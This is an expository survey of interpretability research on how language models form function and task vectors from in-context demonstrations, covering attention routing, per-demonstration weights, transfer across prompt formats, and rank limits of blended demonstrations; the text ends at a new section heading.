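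The interpretable features often represent the kind of output rather than the full mapping from input to output. According to the forum post, the feature for the past-tense task is active wherever a past-tense verb is likely to come next, whether or not the present tense came before. This fits the idea that the model uses the demonstrations to identify a familiar kind of output and the query to determine the specific one.

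Cleaning also shares a weakness with the trained vectors of Yang, Cho and colleagues. Because it uses correct answers, it can strengthen features that help with the task but played little part in the original vector. Cleaned vectors sometimes worked better than the originals, and at earlier layers. The forum post describes the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. But the method failed when it started from random weights, so the features already in the vector do matter. A cautious researcher would report only features that were active before cleaning and check each one separately.

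### What a reading supports

If the top words for a vector are "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", we can reasonably say that the vector contains information about capital cities. But this information may not be what makes the vector work, as Todd and colleagues showed with their rebuilt vectors. We also can't conclude that the vector represents the mapping from countries to capitals, because a prompt with shuffled labels contains the same cities. A vector from shuffled prompts is therefore a useful control for readings too, since any words that appear in both readings could come from the prompt's vocabulary alone.

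An unreadable vector supports much weaker conclusions. Pythia's translation vector looks like noise through the lens, but it still recovers most of the benefit of the examples. A vector for an invented code that pairs "hot" with "lamp" would probably be unreadable, since no word or familiar feature describes the code. But some vectors for translating French are also unreadable, and the model learned that task in training, so unreadability is not a reliable sign of task learning. Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias towards familiar tasks. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that their search for separate task features assumes that the model classifies the task instead of learning it. Finding such features for antonyms and capitals therefore cannot show that in-context learning always works this way.

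## Tracing how the separate examples form the vector

The vectors discussed so far come from whole prompts, and most are averages over many prompts, so they cannot show what any one demonstration contributed. To find out, researchers block some of the paths that carry information from the demonstrations to the last token, and see what still reaches it.

### Labels as gathering points

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that information from the demonstrations reaches the last token in two steps. In early layers, information from the text of each demonstration moves into the label that follows it, such as "Positive" after a film review. In later layers, information moves to the last token from the labels rather than from the reviews.

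They tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four classification datasets and one demonstration per class. Stopping the labels from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to random other words, had little effect. They then discarded the demonstrations and kept only the hidden states of the labels and of formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J gave the same answer as before 89% of the time, and its accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they supplied the same words as plain text, accuracy was 40.8%, so the hidden states must contain information from the reviews. Without the formatting words' states, the model tended to produce common words such as "the" instead of labels.

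This left open whether each label gathers information only from its own demonstration. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) cut every connection in Gemma-2 2B except those from each input to its own label, and from the labels and the query to the last token. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. With ten demonstrations, restoring some of the links between demonstrations brought every task to at least 90%.

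They also replaced the information that the outputs pass to the last token. Using information from other correct demonstrations of the same task didn't hurt performance, so the outputs convey the task rather than particular words. Using information from mismatched pairs, such as "Canada" paired with "Beijing", made the model fail on four tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, it seems to need only the kinds of words involved, as the cue account predicts.

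### A vector for each demonstration

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the contribution of each demonstration to a function vector:

1. Run a prompt with $n$ demonstrations and add up the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token. This gives the full vector $v$ for that one prompt.
2. Run the prompt again, but let the last token attend only to demonstration $i$ and the query. The same heads now give a vector $v_i$. Repeat this for each demonstration.
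3. Find the weights that make the sum of these vectors as close as possible to the full vector, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts:

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

4. Add the fitted sum to zero-shot runs and compare its effect with that of the full vector.

The experiments used prompts with 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations on three Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion weights and three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. Five of the ten tasks were ordinary, such as capitals and past tenses, and the other five included ambiguous demonstrations. On Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the full vector and the fitted sum was at least 0.925, and the average $R^2$ was at least 0.875. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect fit.

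With 3 and 5 demonstrations, the fitted sum also reproduced most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. A smaller check with 20 demonstrations gave these figures:

| Model and task | Cosine similarity | $R^2$ | Accuracy relative to the full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, capitals | 0.92 | 0.84 | 94% |
| Gemma-2 2B, past tense with ambiguous verbs | 0.87 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Gemma-2 9B, capitals | 0.85 | 0.69 | 112% |
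| Gemma-2 9B, past tense with ambiguous verbs | 0.91 | 0.81 | 82% |

The sum with the worst fit had the strongest relative effect, so a close fit does not reliably show that two vectors will work equally well. The percentages in the last column are relative to the full vector, not to real demonstrations, so a sum could score 100% by matching a vector that hardly works.

A single set of weights might not have fit all prompts, even though the output of an attention head is a weighted sum by definition. The attention weights normally vary from prompt to prompt, and hiding the other demonstrations could change them further.

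As a control, Wang and colleagues used demonstration vectors from other prompts for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80–0.85 and the $R^2$ 0.70–0.80. Most of the fit therefore comes from what all demonstrations of a task have in common, and a smaller part from the particular demonstrations in the prompt. This overlap also makes the individual weights hard to determine. If five demonstrations produced identical vectors, any five weights with the same total would fit equally well.

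### Ambiguous demonstrations

The weights matter more when demonstrations support different tasks. In the prompt "cat → cats, sheep → sheep, deer → deer, dog →", the first demonstration fits only the task "plural", while the other two also fit "copy". Suppose each demonstration's vector has two numbers, its support for "plural" and its support for "copy". The vector is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.2, 0.8) for each of the others.

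| Weights on cat, sheep and deer | Weighted sum | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (0.47, 0.53) | dog |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | (0.68, 0.32) | dogs |

The demonstrations' own vectors are the same in both rows. The model gets the right answer in the second row only because it gives more weight to the informative demonstration.

Real models need something like this. Bakalova and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs, such as "put", don't change in the past tense. The full model answered correctly 95% of the time. Cutting the links between demonstrations lowered accuracy to 56%, and most of the errors were copies of the query. On ordinary past-tense prompts, accuracy was still 93% after the same cut.

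Wang and colleagues found that the links between demonstrations change how the function-vector heads distribute their attention. In similar prompts with three unambiguous verbs out of ten, those three received 32% of the attention to demonstrations when the demonstrations could not attend to one another, close to the 30% expected from an even split. With the links intact, they received 61%. The links also raised the unambiguous verbs' share of the total fitted weight, from 46% to 77% in prompts with two such verbs out of five.

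In ordinary prompts, where all the demonstrations are informative, the links instead make attention more even. Without them, the heads attend more to the most recent demonstrations. With ten demonstrations of capitals, the links moved the average position of the attention from 6.0 to 5.4, and perfectly even attention would give 5.5.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

The keys of earlier tokens and a vector from the last token (the "attention query", as distinct from the query in the prompt) determine how much weight an attention head gives each earlier token, and the values determine what it copies from them. Links between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing either the weights or the values. In the example above, information from "cat → cats" might instead change the vectors for "sheep" and "deer" to (0.6, 0.4). Equal weights would then give (0.73, 0.27),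 and the answer would again be "dogs".

To separate the two routes, Wang and colleagues combined activations from two runs, one with the links cut (0) and one with them intact (1). Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy of the resulting function vector on zero-shot prompts when the attention queries and keys come from run $a$ and the values from run $b$. The contribution of where the head looks is its average effect under the two kinds of values:

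$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The contribution of what it copies, $\phi_V$, is defined the same way with the roles reversed. For instance, if $F(0,0)$ is 40%, $F(1,0)$ is 70%, $F(0,1)$ is 45% and $F(1,1)$ is 80%, then looking contributes 32.5 percentage points and copying contributes 7.5. These add up to the full gain of 40 points.

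The table counts the combinations of model, task, number of demonstrations and order in which each route contributed at least 5 points.

| Route that helped | Ordinary tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only | 25 | 93 |
| Copying only | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 12 | 53 |
| Neither | 48 | 31 |
| Total | 90 | 180 |

Where the head looks matters more than what it copies. Changes to where it looks helped in 146 of the 180 ambiguous settings, while changes to the values it copies helped in 56 and sometimes reduced accuracy. On ordinary tasks, neither kind of change helped in more than half of the settings, which fits the finding that these prompts often need little interaction between demonstrations.

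The heads' preference for clear demonstrations depends partly on the demonstrations' keys. When Wang and colleagues gave the ambiguous demonstrations keys from clear ones, the preference disappeared. The preference also depends on the query. On most ambiguous tasks, a query computed after unrelated demonstrations shifted attention away from the clear demonstrations, whereas changing only the prompt's final input mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations. On the capitalisation task, however, the final input had the larger effect on which demonstrations the heads preferred.

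But the attention query may not need to specify the exact task. In an exploratory test, queries from prompts that only copied the inputs, or that reversed inputs and outputs, often worked about as well as those from correct prompts.

### Prompts that mix tasks

Ambiguous demonstrations are all consistent with one task, but *Everything Everywhere All at Once* examines prompts that mix demonstrations of several incompatible tasks, with 20 for each task in random order. In one prompt, the demonstrations gave sums in digits, English, French or Spanish, and the query was "91 + 83". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, rather than 25% each.

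GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also divided their probability between tasks, but all three models gave some tasks more than others. When the options were to name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalise its name, GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to the capital. All three models gave almost no probability to tasks that required the last letter of a word. The split applies mainly to the first token of an answer, after which the model tends to continue with a single task.

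A smaller model without such preferences gave a cleaner result. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million weights to pick out one of eight characters, with only one task in each training prompt. They then tested it on prompts that mixed examples of two tasks. The probability it gave to each task's answer roughly matched that task's share of the examples, so each answer got about 50% when the prompt was split evenly.

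The task vectors show a similar pattern. On a two-dimensional plot of task vectors from Llama-3 8B, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between those for the single tasks, at positions that reflected the mixture. The plot's axes were chosen to separate the tasks, so it would not show any differences in other directions.

The researchers also patched in blends made directly from two single-task vectors:

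$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_A + (1 - \lambda) v_B$$

Blending the vectors raised the probability of both tasks' answers, but irrelevant outputs received more probability than with real mixed prompts, and the split between the tasks followed $\lambda$ less closely. Blending therefore explains only part of how the model handles a mixed prompt.

### Why a weighted sum fits several theories

These results suggest that the model accumulates evidence about the task, with each demonstration adding to a shared vector and clearer demonstrations adding more. Bayesian inference adds up evidence in the same way, because each demonstration multiplies the odds of a task and so adds a term to the log odds. "Sheep → sheep" is equally likely under "plural" and "copy", so it adds zero to the log odds between them, which fits the low weight on ambiguous demonstrations.

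But one step of gradient descent is also a sum with one term per demonstration, $y_i x_i^\top$. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes another reading, in which the vector acts as a single blended demonstration. All of these theories predict a good linear fit, so finding one can't distinguish between them.

The simplest gradient-descent construction requires an attention head to attend most to demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query. Bakalova and colleagues removed any such resemblance by replacing the keys or attention queries with those from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed on any of their five tasks. This is evidence against that construction for these tasks, but not against every algorithm that resembles gradient descent.

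The results on mixed prompts are hard to explain as exact Bayesian inference. Suppose a prompt has 12 demonstrations of one task and 8 of another, and each demonstration is 20 times more likely under its own task than under the other. A Bayesian learner that assumes every prompt has a single task would favour the first task by $20^4$, or 160,000 to 1. The small GPT-2 model had seen only single-task prompts in training, yet it split its probability roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations of each task. This looks more like averaging evidence than multiplying it. A Bayesian learner that expected the task to change from line to line could produce the same split, but nothing in the model's training would have taught it to expect that.

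In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) distinguish the claim that a hidden state is a blend of task vectors from the stronger claim that the proportions of the blend equal the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas and fitted its hidden state as a blend of three persona vectors. The coefficient for the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This supports the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because many rules for combining evidence would produce a similar rise. Testing the second claim requires knowing the correct probabilities for each prompt, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge they did not have for a pretrained model.

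## Testing whether a vector represents the task or the prompt format

The demonstrations in a prompt share a layout, a language and a form of answer as well as a task, and a vector that sums or averages over them will keep all of these. A vector from "hot → cold, up → down" might represent "give the opposite" or "give the opposite in English, as one word after an arrow". Either kind of vector would work equally well on other English prompts with arrows.

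To tell them apart, a researcher can extract a vector from one way of posing the task and apply it to another. There are then two things to compare. One is the effect: does the transferred vector work as well as a vector made in the new format? The other is the vectors themselves, usually by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

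The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose a vector has four numbers, which stand for "antonym", "plural", "open-ended prompt" and "multiple-choice prompt". The antonym vector is (1, 0, 3, 0) in open-ended prompts and (1, 0, 0, 3) in multiple-choice prompts, and the plural vector in open-ended prompts is (0, 1, 3, 0). The two antonym vectors have a similarity of only 0.1, while the antonym and plural vectors from open-ended prompts have a similarity of 0.9. A low similarity can therefore occur just because the format numbers are much larger than the task numbers, even when the two vectors contain the same information about the task. Subtracting the average vector for each format before comparing would reduce this problem.

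### New layouts and ordinary sentences

The smallest change to the prompt format is to the labels and punctuation around the words. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from prompts that marked inputs with "Q:" and outputs with "A:", then added the vectors to prompts in 20 other layouts, with markers such as "input:" and "output:", "x:" and "f(x):", or an arrow. The figures are GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks.

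| Layout | Shuffled labels | With vector | Zero-shot | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| 20 others | 32.3% | 76.2% | 6.2% | 40.0% |

With new layouts, the vectors lost about 15% of their benefit on shuffled-label prompts and 35% on zero-shot prompts. These are large losses for a change of punctuation, although Todd and colleagues describe the results as similar to those with the original layouts, apart from greater variance. The loss may be larger on zero-shot prompts because they contain no examples to show the model how the new layout works.

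They also inserted the vectors into ordinary sentences, at the last token of the prompt and at every token GPT-J generated after it. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared within the first five generated tokens.

| Sentence | Antonym | French | Capitalise | Past tense | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55% | 51% | 94% | 49% | 83% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 68% | 42% | 85% | 67% | 72% |
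| When I think of x, I usually | 61% | 19% | 76% | 16% | 36% |
| I looked it up in a dictionary and it turns out that it means | 46% | 46% | 98% | 56% | 81% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 53% | 44% | 82% | 57% | 77% |

Without a vector, accuracy was at most 12.5% for capitalising and below 3% for the other four tasks. The country-to-capital vector had a similar effect in a separate set of sentences. When the prompt was "If you ever travel to [country], you have to visit", the vector raised the share of continuations that named the capital from 23% to 70%.

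The last row of the table is the best evidence that the antonym vector conveys opposition. Its sentence calls for a synonym and looks nothing like the original prompts, yet the vector made GPT-J continue "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for" with "correct". The scores can't be compared with those on zero-shot prompts, because an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in five tokens. Four of the sentences also lead naturally to a single word related to x. On the other sentence, "When I think of x, I usually", three of the five vectors worked much less well.

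The French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate the word and then continue in French. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than word-by-word translation. But the vector may just make French text more likely in general, which would affect the whole continuation because they added it at every step.

### Reworded templates

Nadaf changed the wording as well as the layout, using templates in four styles. For antonyms, these included "The opposite of big is", "antonym(big) =", "What is the antonym of big?" and "Antonym relation: big maps to". Nadaf tested the vector from each template on the other seven, which gives 56 pairs per task and 4,032 over the 12 tasks and six models. These are some of the results for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, with the recovered shares that follow from them:

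| Task | No examples | Vector from same template | Vector from other templates | Five examples | Recovered share, same template | Recovered share, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 76% | 93% | 95% |
| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% | 88% | 92% | 102% |
| Country to capital | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% | 84% | 77% | 73% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% | 96% | 85% | 64% |
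| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% | 86% | 91% | 32% |

Changing the template reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks, with an average loss of 2 to 6 percentage points depending on the model. The largest loss on this model was 18 points, for Spanish. Because the model already translated more than half of the words without help, this loss removed most of the vector's benefit, as measured by the recovered share.

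Nadaf attributes the Spanish result to a few templates that gave weak vectors, and this explanation seems to hold more widely. Vectors that worked well on their own template also tended to work well on others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. For antonyms, accuracy on the same template ranged from 10% for "big has the opposite meaning of" to 92% for "Given the word big, the antonym is". Transfer between styles, such as from a question to a formula, was no worse than transfer within a style on any of the six models.

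The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors predicted almost nothing about transfer accuracy. In a regression on transfer accuracy, the task explained 40–58% of the variance, and adding similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. There were exceptions, such as the colour task in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59.

A serious limitation is that nearly all the templates already name the task, so a vector could help just by making the model answer directly. The results show that the vectors still help when the prompt is reworded, but not that they determine which task the model does. Researchers could check this by applying the plural vector to prompts about capitals. If accuracy rose as much as with the capital vector, the benefit would not be specific to the task.

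### Instructions in place of demonstrations

A larger change to the prompt is to replace the demonstrations with a description of the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues did this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from demonstrations, using about 50 of the tasks in Todd's collection. They had a larger model write the instructions and kept the five that worked best for each task and model.

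A prompt without demonstrations has no labels to shuffle, so the researchers needed another baseline for scoring attention heads. They replaced the instruction with random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia or an instruction for a different task, and averaged the scores. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

The top heads for instructions and demonstrations were mostly different. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in the Llama model with 3 billion weights and four in the model with 8 billion. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance. The baselines may account for some of the difference. The baseline for instructions was a fragment of Wikipedia, which doesn't indicate the type of answer, while the shuffled-label prompt used for demonstrations does. So a head that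 conveys only the type of answer could score well with instructions but not with demonstrations.

Adding both vectors together usually worked better than adding either one alone, but adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. Some of the benefit therefore comes from adding a larger vector, so the improvement is not good evidence that the two vectors contain different information.

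Davidson and colleagues also built hybrid vectors. Some used instructions to choose the heads and demonstrations to compute their average outputs, and others did the reverse. Both kinds did worse than ordinary vectors, but the hybrids whose heads were chosen using instructions usually did better than the others. The researchers conclude that the heads for instructions also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

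The heads' causal scores give less support to this asymmetry, because the demonstration heads had the larger relative effect on the other type of prompt. On demonstration prompts, the instruction heads had 16–25% of the average effect of the demonstration heads. On instruction prompts, the demonstration heads had 28–50% of the effect of the instruction heads.

The study left out six classification tasks, including sentiment, because the instructions often did not specify the form of the answer. Format matters a great deal in these tasks. Davidson and colleagues also point out that their method's failure to find a common representation does not prove that none exists.

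### French and multiple-choice versions

*Causality ≠ Invariance* tests the largest changes in prompt format. The researchers used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. They wrote 50 prompts for each concept in each of three formats, 1,050 in all. The formats were open-ended English, open-ended French and English multiple choice, in which the model had to give the letter of one of four options. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

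They looked for two kinds of attention head. To find the heads that drive the model's answers, they used much the same patching method as Todd and colleagues, but averaged the scores over all three formats. To find heads that encode the concept whatever the format, they used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience:

1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
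2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for each pair of prompts.
3. Give each pair a 1 if the two prompts have the same concept, regardless of format, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the ones and zeros. This is the head's score.

In an invented example with four prompts, head A follows the concept and head B follows the format:

| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Head A | Head B |
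|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, open-ended and multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plurals, open-ended and multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Antonyms and plurals, both open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Antonyms and plurals, both multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Open-ended antonyms and multiple-choice plurals | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Multiple-choice antonyms and open-ended plurals | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Score | | 0.87 | 0 |

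Computing the score requires no intervention on the model, so a head can score highly without affecting the answer. The researchers add up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the sum a concept vector.

The two methods shared none of their top five heads in any model, and at most four of their top 20. The overlap was larger further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the methods shared 28 of their top 100 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

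The function vectors grouped by format rather than by concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of prompt had an average similarity of 0.90, while two function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal if one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, although they kept some information about the format.

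To compare the effects, the researchers used ambiguous prompts with three demonstrations of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two of English-to-French translation. The models tended to translate the query. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French word "salé", and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

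| Prompts used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French tokens begin words such as "sucré" and "doux", which are opposites of "salé". The function vector from French prompts thus conveyed the antonym task and also pushed the model towards French. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model produce the bracket that comes before an answer letter.

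The vector may favour French partly because it favours foreign languages in general. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The general feature for switching to a foreign language that Kharlapenko and colleagues described would have this effect. Once the vector has made a foreign language more likely, the French words in the ambiguous prompt could determine which one the model uses.

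The prompt, rather than the concept vector, seems to determine the output language. In a further test, the researchers mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym.

But concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They worked when the prompt already contained examples of the concept and the model had to choose between two tasks. They therefore barely qualify as task vectors, and the heads that represent the concept most consistently are not the ones that can make the model start the task.

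### Why rewording and multiple choice give different results

Nadaf's vectors worked across templates with little loss, while the function vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance* carried over the format of the prompts they came from. The main reason is probably that the formats in *Causality ≠ Invariance* differed more. All of Nadaf's templates for a task lead to the same short answer in the same language, whereas a multiple-choice prompt requires the model to compare options and give a letter, and a French prompt requires a different word. Function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice prompts with the chosen word, so the letters alone do not explain the separation.

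The extraction methods also differ in how much of the prompt format they remove. Nadaf's method subtracts the zero-shot average, which removes much of the template's contribution, whereas a function vector keeps any information about the format that the selected heads carry.

Nearly orthogonal vectors can still have related effects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* patched head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another, where unrelated inputs had replaced the original ones. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 23 percentage points in open-ended English prompts, even though the representations in the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Three of the five most effective heads were the usual function-vector heads, and none were among the top concept heads. Patching in the other direction raised the probability by at most 2 points.

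A difference in strength could explain why this patching result seems to conflict with the "salty" example, where the multiple-choice vector produced a bracket. Patching replaced one head's output at its normal strength, while the steering experiment added the outputs of five heads at ten times their normal strength, which would amplify the information about the format as well as the task.

### Which format changes to include

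Before calling a vector a representation of the task, an experimenter should test it on at least three kinds of change:

1. New wording and layout, in prompts that do not name the task. Ordinary sentences are a good choice, especially ones that invite a different answer.
2. A different language, with a record of which language the model answers in.
3. A different form of answer, such as multiple choice, with letters in one version and words in another.

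A claim that a vector represents the task, however a user poses it, also requires a comparison with instructions. In each new format, the experimenter should compare the transferred vector with one made in that format and with a vector for another task made in the original format. The first comparison shows how much performance is lost by using a vector from a different format, and the second shows whether the benefit is specific to the task. A vector that passes only some of these tests may still represent something narrower, such as "antonyms in open-ended English prompts".

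Answers should be scored separately for task and format. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) replaced the hidden states of the demonstrations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with those from another set of demonstrations. When one set gave the length of a word as "5" and the other as "five", none of the answers switched to the new format. They infer that the hidden states encode templates for the output rather than an abstract task. But the model would also have kept the old format, and scored zero, if the new hidden states had conveyed only "count the letters" and the rest of the prompt had determined the format. Likewise, answering "salty" with "sucré" (French for "sweet") is wrong if only "sweet" counts, but right if the test is whether the vector conveys "give the opposite".

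## Testing whether one vector holds everything learned from the examples

A vector that works in every format may still leave out part of what the model learned from the demonstrations. High accuracy on antonyms or capitals can't rule this out, because a model can do those tasks from a brief description. The informative tasks are those a model does well with demonstrations but badly with a vector.

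### A task vector as one blended demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues predict from theory which tasks will fail in this way. They propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration made by blending the real ones.

They derive this for transformers with linear attention, trained on random regression problems. Each demonstration takes up three tokens, for the input $x_i$, the arrow and the output $y_i$. In the solutions they analyse, the first layer writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations into the hidden state of the final arrow. Leaving out constant factors, this blend consists of

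$$x_{tv} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{tv} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Later layers take steps of gradient descent, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. With the real demonstrations in the prompt, one step estimates the mapping as a matrix proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. Each term in this sum has rank one, which means that it turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, $y_i$. Several terms together can have a higher rank and send different inputs in different directions. When the task vector replaces the demonstrations, only one term is left:

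$$W' = y_{tv}\,x_{tv}^\top, \qquad W'x = y_{tv}\,(x_{tv}^\top x)$$

Suppose the task is to swap $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1)$. The columns of the matrix are its outputs for these two inputs, so it has to be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neither column of $W$ is a multiple of the other, so $W$ has rank two. The real demonstrations $x \to y$ and $y \to x$ together produce $W$, because $yx^\top + xy^\top = W$. Averaging the two demonstrations gives $x_{tv} = y_{tv} = (½, ½)$. The resulting $W'$ maps both queries to (¼, ¼), which is equally close to both answers.

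More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ only if they are identical or exact negatives of each other. All outputs of a rank-one matrix are multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to $x$ multiplies it by $c$, and applying it again gives $c^2x$. This must equal $x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1.

The linear models don't need these blends to do well, since their error was about the same with or without arrow tokens in the prompts. According to the theory, the blends become useful when training randomly deletes tokens, because they serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. A model could therefore contain a vector that works when transplanted but adds little in an ordinary run.

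### Two-way tasks

To test the prediction on a language model, Dong and colleagues mixed familiar tasks with their reverses. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for example, the correct answer is "d". They used Llama 7B with ten demonstrations.

| Pair | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Demonstrations, both directions mixed | Vector, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
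| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Verb and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| "go" and "gone" | 82% | 65% | 55% | 33% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Antonym | – | – | 83% | 73% |
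| Copy | – | – | 100% | 98% |

The clearest failure is the case swap, where the vector conveyed which letter to give but not whether to capitalize it. Accuracy also fell sharply on the "-ing" task, which the model did well with real demonstrations. The results for French, the past tense and "gone" are weak evidence, because the model scored only 52–55% on them with real demonstrations. A model that always worked in one direction would get about half of the answers right, so the model had hardly learned these tasks from the demonstrations.

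The theory allows two exceptions, copying (where $x = y$) and antonyms. Antonyms fit only if the model represents opposites as exact negatives. This is doubtful, since "hot" and "cold" are both adjectives about temperature and appear in similar sentences. The antonym vector may instead work because "give the opposite" describes both directions. But "switch the case" also describes both directions, so this doesn't explain why the case swap fails.

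The dummy query could explain the failures without any limit on rank. If the vector comes from a prompt that ends in a lowercase letter, the arrow's hidden state may already favour a capital as the answer. The vector would then work for lowercase queries and fail for uppercase ones, for about 50% accuracy overall. A researcher could check this by scoring the queries that go in the same direction as the dummy separately from the rest. The dummy's direction should make no difference under the blended-demonstration theory, in which the vector comes only from the demonstrations.

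### From linear attention to language models

Part of the evidence linking the linear models to real ones comes from saliency maps, which multiply each attention weight by how strongly the model's error depends on it. At layer 10 of the language model, each demonstration's output drew mainly on its own pair. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on all the outputs. Inserting the vector worked best at the next layer, layer 13. Changing a later demonstration also altered the vector more than changing an earlier one, as the theory predicts.

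These observations support the claim that the vector forms as a weighted sum. But the rank limit comes from how later layers then apply the vector to a query, and the saliency maps don't test that step. Taken literally, the limit is too strict. A rank-one matrix gives a multiple of the same output for every query, so it could not produce a different capital for each country, yet LLaMA 13B did this with 84% accuracy using the vectors of Hendel and colleagues. The model learned the capitals in training, and the vector only has to select the ability to recall them. The theory doesn't explain why a vector couldn't select an ability to switch case in the same way.

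A task vector can also work much better than one demonstration. In tests on Llama 13B, the vector alone scored 85% on linguistic tasks and 74% on translation, compared with 56% and 58% for a prompt with one real demonstration. On factual knowledge the two were about equal. A blend of demonstrations may be more typical of the task than a random example, and the final version of the paper uses the phrase "representative demonstrations". But in the linear models the vector did only about as well as a single demonstration, so the theory does not explain the difference.

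If one blended demonstration carries too little information, several should carry more, so Dong and colleagues replaced the hidden state of every arrow in few-shot prompts with a separate task vector. On two-way tasks, this was only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points better than replacing just the final arrow. The prompts also contained one to four real demonstrations, so the extra vectors had less to add, but the result still gives only weak support to the idea that rank is the main obstacle.

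### Tasks with several parts

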